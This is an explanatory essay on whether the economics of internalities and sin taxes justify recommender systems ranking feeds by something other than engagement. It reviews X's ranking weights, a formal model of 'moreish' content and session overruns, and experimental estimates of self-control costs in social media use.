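# Internalities and the case for recommender systems departing from revealed engagement

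## Background: engagement ranking, revealed preference and self-imposed costs

An internality is a cost that a person imposes on herself by choosing against her own considered interest. The word is modelled on externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. Economists use internalities to argue for sin taxes, which are meant to reduce consumption of goods that people buy more of than they think wise, such as cigarettes and sugary drinks. A recommender system selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts, videos or products. Most large ones favour whatever the user is likely to click, watch or answer. If people sometimes click and watch against their own considered interest, the reasoning behind sin taxes may also support showing them something other than what their clicks suggest they want.

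### How a feed ranks by engagement

Early recommender systems asked people to rate items. GroupLens, a mid-1990s filter for posts on the discussion network Usenet, collected ratings with a single keystroke and predicted which posts each reader would rate highly. Netflix began with star ratings. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, designers found it hard to get users to rate everything they read or watched, so they turned to behaviour they could record without asking, such as purchases and clicks on headlines. Engagement is the general name for such recorded behaviour, which also includes likes, viewing time and return visits.

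When a user opens a modern feed, the system gathers candidate items and predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each one. It multiplies every prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each item and sorts the items by their totals. Meta uses prediction models of this kind to order Facebook's Feed for more than 2 billion people.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X, formerly Twitter, released its working weights for ranking posts on 13 August 2026. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reader's walk through the code, each request starts from a few thousand candidate posts, the model makes about sixty predictions for each, and 35 posts reach the screen. In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234.

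A hypothetical example, which leaves out every other term, compares two posts from magazines that the user follows. A photograph of a garden has a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.01 per cent chance of a report. Its score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001, or about 0.077. A provocative column has a 2 per cent chance of a like, a 4 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.05 per cent chance of a report, so its score is 0.010 + 0.200 − 0.117 = 0.093. The column ranks first, even though the user is one fifth as likely to like it as the photograph and five times as likely to report it.

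JOPR explains that the weights apply to predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to running totals, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong. The weights also change over time. The weight for a tap on "not interested" was −43.2 in August, and by early December 2026 Mick, in *X AI Algorithm Update*, recorded it at −55.72 and a like at 0.708.

Few platforms rank by engagement alone. X lowers the ranking of repeated posts by the same author and posts from strangers. Writing for Lawfare, a group that included Instagram policy staff listed survey answers and freshness among the signals that recommender systems use. But engagement is still the main signal, for commercial reasons. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in platforms' experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, users of the ranked feeds consistently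 spend more time and return at substantially higher rates. Advertising can't be the whole explanation, since Partnership on AI found engagement dominant even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC, which also need people to use their systems.

### Why treat behaviour as preference?

Engagement ranking relies on an assumption that economists call revealed preference, which is that people prefer what they choose. Paul Samuelson gave the idea its modern form in 1938. Revealed engagement applies it to the feed by treating a click or a minute of viewing as a sign of a preference for more of the same.

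Economists have decent reasons for starting from revealed preference. People know things about their own tastes that no outsider knows. They also have to give something up when they make a choice, but almost nothing when they answer a survey. Starting from people's choices also makes it harder for experts to pass off their own dislikes as other people's welfare. Even O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), who favor taxing unhealthy food, accept in *Optimal taxes for sin goods* that most people know better than any economist what is in their best interests.

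O'Donoghue and Rabin consider it a good working assumption that people choose what is best for them, but they reject treating it as true by definition. In a 2003 passage reproduced in the course notes *O’Donoghue and Rabin 2003 on Paternalism* (2015), they wrote that economists "will and should be ignored" if they keep insisting that becoming a heroin addict must be optimal for the addict merely because she chose it.

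Engagement is weaker evidence of preference than a purchase. A shopper compares several products and pays for one, while a feed user reacts to an item the system has already shown her, often before she can tell what it contains, and spends seconds rather than money. Partnership on AI says clickbait lies "entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Viewing time has a similar weakness. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of the formula Twitter released in 2023, treats the apparent absence of viewing time as good news because ranking on such signals amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". X's 2026 formula includes viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per predicted second.

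### Where the idea of an internality comes from

The idea of internalities began with experiments in which psychologists watched pigeons, rats and eventually students make the same choice hundreds of times. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argued that choices spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to save, can be predictably bad by the person's own standards. They used "melioration" to mean picking the option that is most rewarding right now while ignoring how that choice affects later rewards. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, called the ignored effect an internality, a within-person externality.

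Their illustration is a diner with free caviar and free hamburger. Caviar palls if she has eaten a lot of it lately; hamburger doesn't. A far-sighted diner rations caviar so that it stays special. A meliorator eats it until it gives no more pleasure than the hamburger, and by then she has lost a lasting source of enjoyment. Put formally, a person who weighs everything keeps consuming until

value now + μ × effect on later value = cost

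with μ equal to 1. The meliorator behaves as if μ were 0. Most people, presumably, fall somewhere between, and the size of an internality depends both on how far μ falls short of 1 and on how large the later effect is.

An earlier experiment by Herrnstein's group, described in the 1993 paper, shows the pattern. Seventeen people had ten minutes to earn two cents per press on either of two keys. The wait after pressing one key was always two seconds shorter than after pressing the other, but the more often a person had used the faster key in their last ten presses, the longer the waits became on both. Pressing only the slower key would have earned the most, but nobody did this. More than 40 per cent chose the faster key at least nine times in ten. Pressing only that key would have earned about two thirds of the maximum.

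It is unclear how much we can learn about temptation from this, because the experimenters had not told anyone the rule. Herrnstein and colleagues separated cognitive causes (people don't notice the later effect, or can't work out what to do about it) from motivational ones (they know and give in anyway). In their own experiments, explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly solved the problem.

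Present bias is the standard model of giving in. A present-biased person puts extra weight on whatever happens now. In the form that economists took over from David Laibson's work of 1997, she values her prospects as

U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

where U₀ is her utility in the current period, U₁ and U₂ are her utility in later ones, and δ is ordinary impatience, which shrinks each further period by the same proportion. By itself δ never upsets a plan. The extra factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, does, because "now" keeps moving.

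Suppose that watching videos for an hour at eleven at night gives a user 6 units of enjoyment and 8 units of tiredness the next day. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. In the morning, both the enjoyment and the tiredness are in the future, so she discounts both by β. The hour is then worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.7 × 8 = −1.4, and she plans to go to bed instead. At eleven, the enjoyment is immediate and she discounts only the tiredness. The hour is now worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = +0.4, so she watches, although she has learned nothing new since the morning. Her morning plan weighted enjoyment and tiredness equally, and by that weighting the hour leaves her 2 units worse off. This loss is the internality. With tiredness fixed at 8 units, the same reversal happens whenever the enjoyment is between 5.6 and 8 units.

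According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, scores of experiments have found such reversals, with people switching from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as the two draw near, though the pattern did not appear when experimenters paid out small sums within a single session. A person who foresees her own reversals may want a commitment device, a restriction on her future choices such as a daily time limit, while a naive person underestimates them and sees no need for one. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue, with potato chips as their example, that a slight present bias can do a lot of damage when people decide afresh each day, because they can give in every day. This seems to apply even more to feeds, where people face a new decision every few seconds.

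### The rational addict and the cigarette tax

Habit alone does not produce an internality. The benchmark model of a habit without one is still the rational addiction model that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988. In their model, past smoking builds up a stock that makes the next cigarette more desirable and life in general a little worse. The smoker foresees this and smokes if the pleasure outweighs all the future harm to her. On this account, a government is justified in taxing her only for the harm she does to others, not for her own sake.

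Economists tested Becker and Murphy's model by asking whether smokers respond to future prices. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) studied months in which an American state had passed a cigarette tax but not yet begun to collect it. They found in birth records that mothers smoked less during those months, so smokers do look ahead. But when Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to the model, it also predicted that smokers would look ahead, so they could not use their data to tell which version was right.

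The two models have very different implications for policy. Gruber and Köszegi estimated the harm that smokers do to themselves at $30.45 per pack, counting only years of life lost. This is roughly 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to others. Even with a mild present bias (a β of 0.9 over a month), the optimal tax was at least about a dollar per pack higher than for rational addicts. They conceded that they had not proved present bias in smoking, though indirect evidence suggests it. Of high-school seniors who smoked and said they would not be smoking in five years, only 31 per cent had quit by then.

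*Optimal sin taxes* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2006) extended the argument from cigarettes to unhealthy food, and from one typical consumer to a population in which some people have self-control problems and others have none. Their 2005 companion article explains that a small tax can still do good because it stops people with poor self-control from making purchases that do them considerable harm, while fully self-controlled people give up only purchases that were barely worth making. Later economists have applied the approach to other goods, and the best-known result is an optimal soda tax.

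### Neighbours of the internality

Complaints about social media often combine several kinds of harm, only some of which are internalities. Suppose a user forwards a false rumour about a local shopkeeper, enjoys the reaction and forgets about it, and the shopkeeper loses customers. That loss is an externality, and the user may have chosen well by her own standards. The difference affects who gains from a correction. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) point out in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* that the benefit of correcting an internality goes to the same person whose consumption the correction reduces.

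Suppose a retired man takes up chess videos, knowing that each week of watching will make the next harder to skip, and judges the pleasure worth it. He is a rational addict in Becker and Murphy's sense, and he can watch for long hours and have a strong habit without having an internality.

A user who clicks on the headline "Minister resigns" and finds a story about a golf club committee has acted on a false belief, and economists disagree about how to classify her mistake. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, count biased beliefs and inattention as sources of internalities, along with lapses of self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin separate false beliefs from self-control problems because a person with a false belief holds it in the morning as well as at night, so letting her commit herself in advance does not help. An honest headline would help her, but it would not help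 someone watching videos at eleven at night who knows exactly what she is getting. The argument for changing feeds rests mostly on cases of this second kind.

A user can also regret a choice that was reasonable when she made it. Suppose she spends two hours on a well-reviewed documentary and finds it dull. She wishes she had spent the evening differently, but given what she knew beforehand, she would have made the same choice with better self-control. Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about drinks, where someone may accept a health risk because she enjoys the drink more than she minds the risk. They write that an analyst has to measure the harm that people underestimate, not the whole harm. A survey that counted every regretted evening as an internality would therefore produce too high an estimate.

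### The argument in five premises

The case for departing from revealed engagement closely follows the argument for sin taxes and needs five premises. If the first fails, the rest don't matter, but a cautious correction of unknown size would still be possible if the third failed.

1. Engagement can diverge from welfare. Some evidence already points this way. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a team led by Ziv Epstein surveyed the values of 715 X users and found that the "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them. In the experiments of *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), feeds ranked by people's stated values differed substantially from their engagement-driven ones. Values are not welfare, though, and a post that offends a user may be well worth her reading.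 The premise would be in trouble if people, asked in a calm moment, mostly endorsed what engagement ranking had given them. It would also lapse if the wishes of the moment were the ones that ought to count.

2. The divergence is measurable. Gruber and Köszegi's failure to tell two kinds of smoker apart is a warning here, since it suggests that records of behaviour may not be enough, however detailed they are. Researchers have to add something, such as people's predictions of their own use or their willingness to pay for a limit, and economists have produced estimates of digital addiction in this way. If reasonable methods gave wildly different answers for the same people, or if the answers swung with the wording of a question, there would be no stable quantity to measure.

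3. The measurement can set the size of a correction. For a taxed good the rule is short: where a dollar counts the same in everyone's hands, Allcott and colleagues show, the best tax equals the average internality plus the average externality at the margin. A feed has no price to raise. Someone has to turn a cost per hour into a change in the ranking of particular items, and an average over all hours may say little about which items to move. Large differences between users would hurt this premise too, because a correction that suits the average user could then be wrong for most of them.

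4. Corrected systems leave users better off. This is a prediction, and experiments on real feeds can refute it. Users might report no improvement, or take the hour they saved to a rival app, much as a soda drinker may turn to sweets. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that a policy aimed at one error can make another one worse.

5. Someone has the standing to make the correction. If users could easily do the job themselves, nobody else would need to. So far they mostly don't: platform staff at Partnership on AI's workshop said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control, although clumsy controls may be partly to blame. Markets may not fill the gap either. Gruber and Köszegi expected that if one firm sold smokers a drug to make cigarettes painful, another would sell the antidote. But weak self-help does not by itself entitle a platform or a government to step in. Users who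 understood a correction and still rejected it would count heavily against this premise, and so would a corrector with its own stake in what people watch.

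## Why longer sessions need not mean happier users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a party host to explain how a platform can harm its users without any bad motive. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing, and the host refills it because he wants her to enjoy herself. The refill is welcome if she loved the chips, but it makes things worse if she was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

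The platform in their model aims to make users happy, not to make a profit. It cannot measure their happiness directly, so it goes by how long they stay. Giving up advertisements would not solve this problem, though selling them may cause others. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds by their past activity would make the same mistake.

### A user with two systems

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as her real ones. The names come from psychology, but the model doesn't rely on any particular theory of the mind.

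The user meets items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. The probability p is called moreishness, after food that makes people want one more bite. While system 2 is interested, it gains v from an average item. After each item, it stays interested with probability q, called the span. Once it loses interest, it gains nothing from later items in the session. Every item also takes time that she could have spent elsewhere, worth W per item.

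Her session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested, and she stays whichever system is in control. Since interest ends after each item with probability 1 − q, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to throw a six. Each item brings her a net gain of v − W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

Then comes the overrun. System 2 has had enough, but she cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The sum p + p² + p³ + … equals p/(1 − p), which is the average length of the overrun. Each unwanted item costs her W and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases together gives

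expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking the overrun into account. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero. The internality is the term pW/(1 − p), the utility lost to the overrun.

### Fourteen items, three different evenings

Suppose each item a user wants is worth v = 1.5 to her, and the time she spends on any item would be worth W = 1 elsewhere. After each item she wants, the probability that she wants another is q = 0.9, and p is the probability that an item draws her into the next one whether or not she wants it. When p is 0, she views 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, so her utility is 5. When p is 0.8, she views an average of 4 more items that she doesn't want, which lengthens her session to 14 items and lowers her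 utility to 1. At p = 5/6, the unwanted items cancel her entire gain, and above that she stops visiting.

Now suppose the platform keeps p at 0 and finds content that holds her interest for longer, which raises q to 13/14. Her session again lasts 14 items, but her utility is 7. In both cases the average session grows from 10 items to 14, so the two changes are equal improvements when measured by revealed engagement.

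Looking at the full distribution of session lengths would not solve the problem, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. Users with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 have the same distribution as users with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, but if v is 3, the first group gets a utility of 16 per session and the second gets 1.

Moreishness can also come with real value. A good joke, for example, may appeal to system 1 and also be worth more to system 2. Suppose an item's value is 1.5 + 0.4p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from 10 items to 11 and raises utility from 5 to 6, the highest this user can reach. At p = 0.8, the session is again 14 items long, but utility falls to 4.2.

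| Feed (W = 1) | p | q | v | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 14 | 4.2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 13/14 | 1.5 | 14 | 7 |

### The content manifold and abrupt quitting

A platform cannot set p, q and v directly. It varies features it can observe, such as the topic or length of videos, and each choice produces some combination of the three hidden quantities. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. Some manifolds resemble salad, where the dish people eat more of is usually better, and others resemble junk food, where eating more is not a reliable sign of quality.

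Suppose the platform can change only how moreish its content is. In the first example, its staff would see sessions lengthen from 10 items towards 15 as p rose from 0 to 5/6, while utility, which they can't see, fell from 5 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. As long as she gains anything from visiting, slightly more moreish content would keep her longer, so a platform that maximises engagement makes its content more moreish until she gains nothing. If it goes any further, she quits "cold turkey" and engagement drops from its peak to zero, although every earlier experiment would have shown engagement rising.

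The same thing happens when moreish content is also more valuable. With value at 1.5 + 0.4p, engagement peaks just below p = 0.9, where the session lasts nearly 19 items and utility is again zero. This user's best feed gives her six units of utility, and she would still get five if the platform removed everything moreish.

Higher engagement can also mean lower utility when no temptation is involved. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, then either it is more moreish or it has a longer span and a lower value. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If the series has q = 0.95 and v = 1.2, a user with p = 0 watches 20 items for a utility of 4, when she could have had a utility of 5 from 10 items.

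Her loss is not an internality, since she has no self-control problem and would choose the shorter video if the platform offered it. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) goes further by modelling a fully rational user who wants information she can use. A platform that maximises her attention leaves her no better off than if she had received no information. So evidence that people gain little from a feed does not show that they lack self-control, and an argument modelled on sin taxes needs an estimate of the overrun specifically.

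Maximising engagement does the user little harm on manifolds where no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues put a bound on the loss. Suppose that moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, that every item's value, v, is within 0.01 of 1.5, and that the user's best feed would hold her for ten items. She then loses at most about 0.37 units. If values can differ from 1.5 by as much as 0.1, the bound rises to about 2.2, which is a large part of what she stood to gain. Few general-purpose platforms can have content that uniform.

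Most feeds mix several kinds of content, and users respond to a mixture as if it had the average p, q and v of its sources. Because the harm from moreishness rises much faster than p, the harm done by a moreish video depends on what else is in the feed. If gossip has p = 0.9 and science videos have p = 0.1, both with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, an all-science feed is worth 4.9 to the user and a half-and-half feed is worth 4. An all-gossip feed would be worth −4, so she would never open it. Replacing the first half of the science with gossip lowers the feed's value to her by 0.9, while replacing the rest would lower it by another 8.

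### What other evidence can reveal

Platforms can survey only a small fraction of the sessions they record. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform use surveys to learn what kind of manifold it is on, and then decide how much to trust engagement. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less.

Comparing long and short sessions on the same feed is riskier. On the feed with p = 0.8 and utility 1, their formula gives an average utility of about zero for sessions of 14 items but more than 4 for sessions of 30, because the user wanted most of the items in a session that long. A survey could therefore find that the longest sessions were among the most satisfying, even though moreishness had eliminated four fifths of the user's gain.

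Asking people how long they had meant to stay is more direct. In the model, an average overrun of four items implies that p is 0.8. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and collected ratings after 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, and including both in one analysis halved the effect of length. Regret was also higher at night, even after allowing for length. This fits the model, since W is presumably higher when the alternative is sleep. But participants rated the gap themselves, after the session and alongside their regret, and someone who regrets a session may wrongly remember having meant to keep it short.

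Eliminating the overrun would be a poor goal, because a user who has left for good never overruns, and the user who likes moreish jokes is best off overrunning by one item.

Platforms also know how many people visit. People differ in W, the value of their time per item, and those with a higher W stop visiting first. In the first example, everyone with W below 1.5 visits when p is 0, but only those with W below about 1.07 visit when p is 0.8. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the platform is probably serving junk food.

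Meta researchers have tried to learn more from return visits. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues considered it unrealistic to assume that a user either visits or quits altogether. In their model, every session makes another one more likely. This effect fades quickly for moreish content and lasts for valuable content, and under mild conditions the timing of visits is enough to tell the two apart. Their only demonstration that the method works uses synthetic data. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which people might keep returning to something that does them no good. This is a serious omission, because the higher return rates that Cunningham reported for engagement-ranked feeds could come from value or from habit. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly distinguishes temptation from "enrichment" and uses the distinction to rank items.

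Interface changes give a platform another way to learn about p. Autoplay should raise p, because the next item starts before system 2 can end the session. When a platform turns autoplay off, users who are still interested can press play, so a big drop in viewing suggests that many were not. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular viewers to keep autoplay or switch it off for 10 to 17 days. After adjusting for earlier habits, sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter without autoplay, compared with a usual length of about 56 minutes, and people watched 21 minutes less a day. Moreishness is a natural explanation, but some of those minutes may have played while people were asleep. Several participants said that they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and viewing logs don't show whether anyone was awake.

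Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span. Suppose one item in ten, on average, is a break that takes as long as any other item, has no value and leaves the user's interest unchanged. On the feed with p = 0.8, her utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. With p = 0, it falls from 5 to about 3.9, because she sits through breaks she doesn't need. If many users leave straight after a break, their system 2 had probably lost interest some time before.

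Reactions to such prompts can mislead, though. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a "sleep reminder" campaign that a major short-video platform ran to reduce late-night use. Both late-night and overall use rose and stayed higher. The paper's explanation is that the campaign forced the recommender system to explore, after which it matched videos to users better. The increase therefore doesn't prove that the old content wasn't moreish, because the content had changed.

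The number of options matters too. Having to choose the next video interrupts system 1, but each thumbnail may attract it again. If each has a 10 per cent chance, a screen of ten has a 65 per cent chance. Kleinberg and colleagues find that platforms maximising engagement tend to offer more options than are good for the user. In one of their examples, though, a user who wants a single video gets more utility from two options than from one and also watches less, because she becomes choosier and leaves if neither is good enough.

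### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model assumes that items are independent and identically distributed, but real feeds respond to what people have just watched. *WatchLens* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the main feed the same and varied only how the system picked the videos that followed the one on screen. Sessions were longer when it picked similar ones. A sequence of videos may therefore be moreish even if none of them would be on its own, and a platform that scored videos one at a time would miss this.

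Extended use also wears out a user's interest, which *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models as a stock that runs down. In one version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each item is worth a fixed proportion less than the one before. The user picks a point at which she will leave if she can, and she picks an earlier point when the content is more moreish. As moreishness rises, session length increases, drops suddenly when she decides to stop one item sooner, and then increases again. Engagement and utility still diverge in this version, but a platform would see some warning signs before users quit.

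In the basic model, neither the user nor the platform learns. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the user's system 2 can commit to a pattern of engagement, which the platform observes and responds to. A user might skip every gossip video for a month so that the platform stops showing them. This gives her an alternative to quitting, but sticking to it seems to require the self-control she lacks.

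Learning can also lead people into addictive use. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who learn partly by planning and partly by forming habits. When the recommender system maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly settled into addiction-like use, while users who found most of it non-addictive gradually left. This is the opposite of the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people quit the most moreish feeds. The simulation uses a simplified world with hand-set rewards, so it shows only that this pattern is possible.

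Foresight accounts for much of the difference. The user in the original model does not have to know p, q or v, but her utility is kept from falling below zero only because she correctly estimates what a visit will be worth to her. Suppose in the first example she believes p is 0.5 when it is 0.9. She expects a utility of 4, gets −4, and keeps coming back as long as she holds that belief. Maximising engagement can therefore leave a naive user worse off than if she had never visited, and the platform will never see her quit.

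Some evidence suggests that people have limited foresight about their viewing. Before the Netflix experiment, 95 per cent of participants said they felt in control of how long they watched, yet changing one setting shortened sessions by almost a third. Participants interviewed for the study by Ahmed and colleagues described losing track of time. Viewers can be in control of a long session and enjoy it, and 84 per cent of the Netflix group thought they watched a reasonable amount. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that most people predict their overruns correctly.

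The model also treats the long-run self as the judge of welfare, a choice that many philosophers and economists would dispute. Its utility formula leaves out any pleasure system 1 gets from an item, so watching four unwanted items leaves the user worse off by the four units of time she spent. If her enjoyment counted and were worth one unit per item, the loss would disappear. After trying Netflix without autoplay, about half of the participants planned to turn it back on and about a third planned to leave it off. Those who wanted it back mostly mentioned convenience, and one did not want to leave a comfortable bed to look for the remote. None of them had yet heard that autoplay was adding about 21 minutes to a day's viewing, so their answers do not show whether they would have thought the comfort worth the time.

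## How the self-control cost of social media has been measured

Usage records alone cannot show how long people would have chosen in advance to spend on an app, so researchers have to run experiments. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied about 2,000 American adults this way and concluded that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of the participants' social media use.

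### Paying people to cut down and letting them set limits

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. Allcott and colleagues recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the subject. Participants installed an Android app, Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds what they had on screen. The study focused on six apps: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (counted together as one). At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps, out of 333 minutes on their phones.

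The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Habit formation predicts this pattern, although some participants may have learned that they didn't miss the apps.

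The bonus group heard about the payments three weeks before they began. A rational addict in Becker and Murphy's sense would have started cutting down at once, to weaken the habit before the paid weeks. Participants' early reduction was only about 12 per cent of what full foresight would have produced. Yet they predicted quite accurately how long the effect of the bonus would last, so they seem to have known about the habit but largely failed to act on that knowledge.

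Independently of the bonus, a random 60 per cent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. New limits took effect the next day, so nobody could loosen today's limit on impulse, though most could get extra time, in some cases after a delay. Although the researchers offered no reward for using the limits, 89 per cent of the group set at least one that was strict enough to matter, and 78 per cent still had one in the last weeks of the study. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. The limits would have cut their phone use by 53 minutes a day if they had always kept to them.

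The researchers also asked this group to choose between three more weeks of access to the limits and various sums of money. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for them, since she could close the app whenever she liked.

People with neither a bonus nor limits predicted their own use over the coming weeks. They underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, even though they saw a reminder of their recent use and could earn a reward for accuracy.

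### A model of habit and temptation

To get from these results to an estimate of the internality, Allcott and colleagues needed a model. Time in their model runs in three-week periods. Use in one period adds to a habit stock that carries over into the next:

next stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

A larger stock makes each hour on the apps more attractive, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the habit fades.

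Temptation is modeled as an amount of money per hour, γ. When a user decides whether to spend an hour on the apps, she chooses as if it were worth γ more than she valued it in advance. As with present bias, she therefore uses the apps more than she would have chosen to beforehand. She may also mispredict how tempted she will be. If she expects a temptation of γ̃, her naivete is γ − γ̃.

In the main version of the model, people ignore the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit, which fits their weak response to the announced bonus. Daily use is then

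x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / η

where s is the habit stock, ξ is how much the user likes the apps apart from habit and temptation, and ζ is how much the habit adds to the value of an hour. The price of an hour is p, which is normally zero. The last parameter, η, is the rate at which the value of another hour falls as daily use rises.

The bonus works like a price, because every hour on the apps costs a participant $2.50 in lost earnings. This price reduced use by 0.93 hours a day, so η is 2.50 / 0.93, or about 2.68. The researchers assumed that the limits remove temptation completely. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, in the first three weeks, so γ is 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 per hour.

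| What the researchers observed | What it identifies | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Use falls by 56 minutes a day at $2.50 an hour | Response to price, η | 2.68 |
| The fall persists at 19 and then 12 minutes after payments end | Persistence of habit, ρ, and its strength, ζ | 0.30 and 3.08 |
| Limits cut use by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks | Temptation, γ | $1.09 per hour |
| People underestimate their use by 6.1 minutes | Naivete, γ − γ̃ | $0.27 per hour |

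On these figures, people foresee about three quarters of their own temptation. If limits remove only part of the temptation, which seems likely given how often people allowed themselves extra time, γ is higher than $1.09. Several other methods, including one based on how much people valued the bonus, gave estimates of γ between about $1 and $3.

### From 24 minutes to 48

The 24 minutes leave out the habit that excess use creates. According to the estimates above, each minute that people cut in one period takes another 0.34 minutes off their use in the next. If temptation disappeared, use would fall by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, by 33 in the next three and by 38 in the three after that. The reduction would eventually settle at

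24.3 / (1 − ζρ / (η(1 − ρ))) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31 per cent of the original 153 minutes.

The experiment did not show this growth. The same estimates imply a reduction of about 41 minutes a day for people with limits by the fourth three-week period, but the actual reduction shrank slightly over time, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. If habits do respond differently, the long-run figure is too high.

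The limits reduced use by 16 per cent, and the 31 per cent figure is an extrapolation that relies on the habit effects of a different treatment. It is not obviously inflated, because most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger effects, as did reweighting the sample to resemble American adults. But the habit parameters are imprecise (the 95 per cent confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.11 to 0.49), so a range of roughly 15 to 30 per cent describes the evidence better than a single number.

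### How the cost varies and what it amounts to

Overuse also varies widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They estimated this spread from how strict people's limits were. Naive users set no limits and so appear to have no problem, which means the true share of people with little or no overuse may be smaller.

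The survey answers vary similarly. About 42 per cent of participants were content with how much they used their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut down by more than a fifth. Both treatments improved survey outcomes two to three times as much among people who had initially expressed more interest in restricting their use.

The cost in money is modest. When a user goes past the point at which she would have chosen in advance to stop, the first extra minute costs her almost nothing, because it is worth nearly as much to her as the alternative. By the last extra minute, she is losing $1.09 an hour. The average loss is half that rate, so 24.3 extra minutes a day cost her about $0.22, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people would give up for three weeks of limits, which is some evidence that the model has the right order of magnitude.

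In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues extrapolate the $4.62 to 254 million American social media users and get a loss of about $20.3 billion a year, or roughly $80 per user. They compare this with estimates that a single platform generates $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A person can use an app more than she wants to and still be much better off with it than without it. A correction that made feeds so dull that people left could easily harm users more than their overuse does now.

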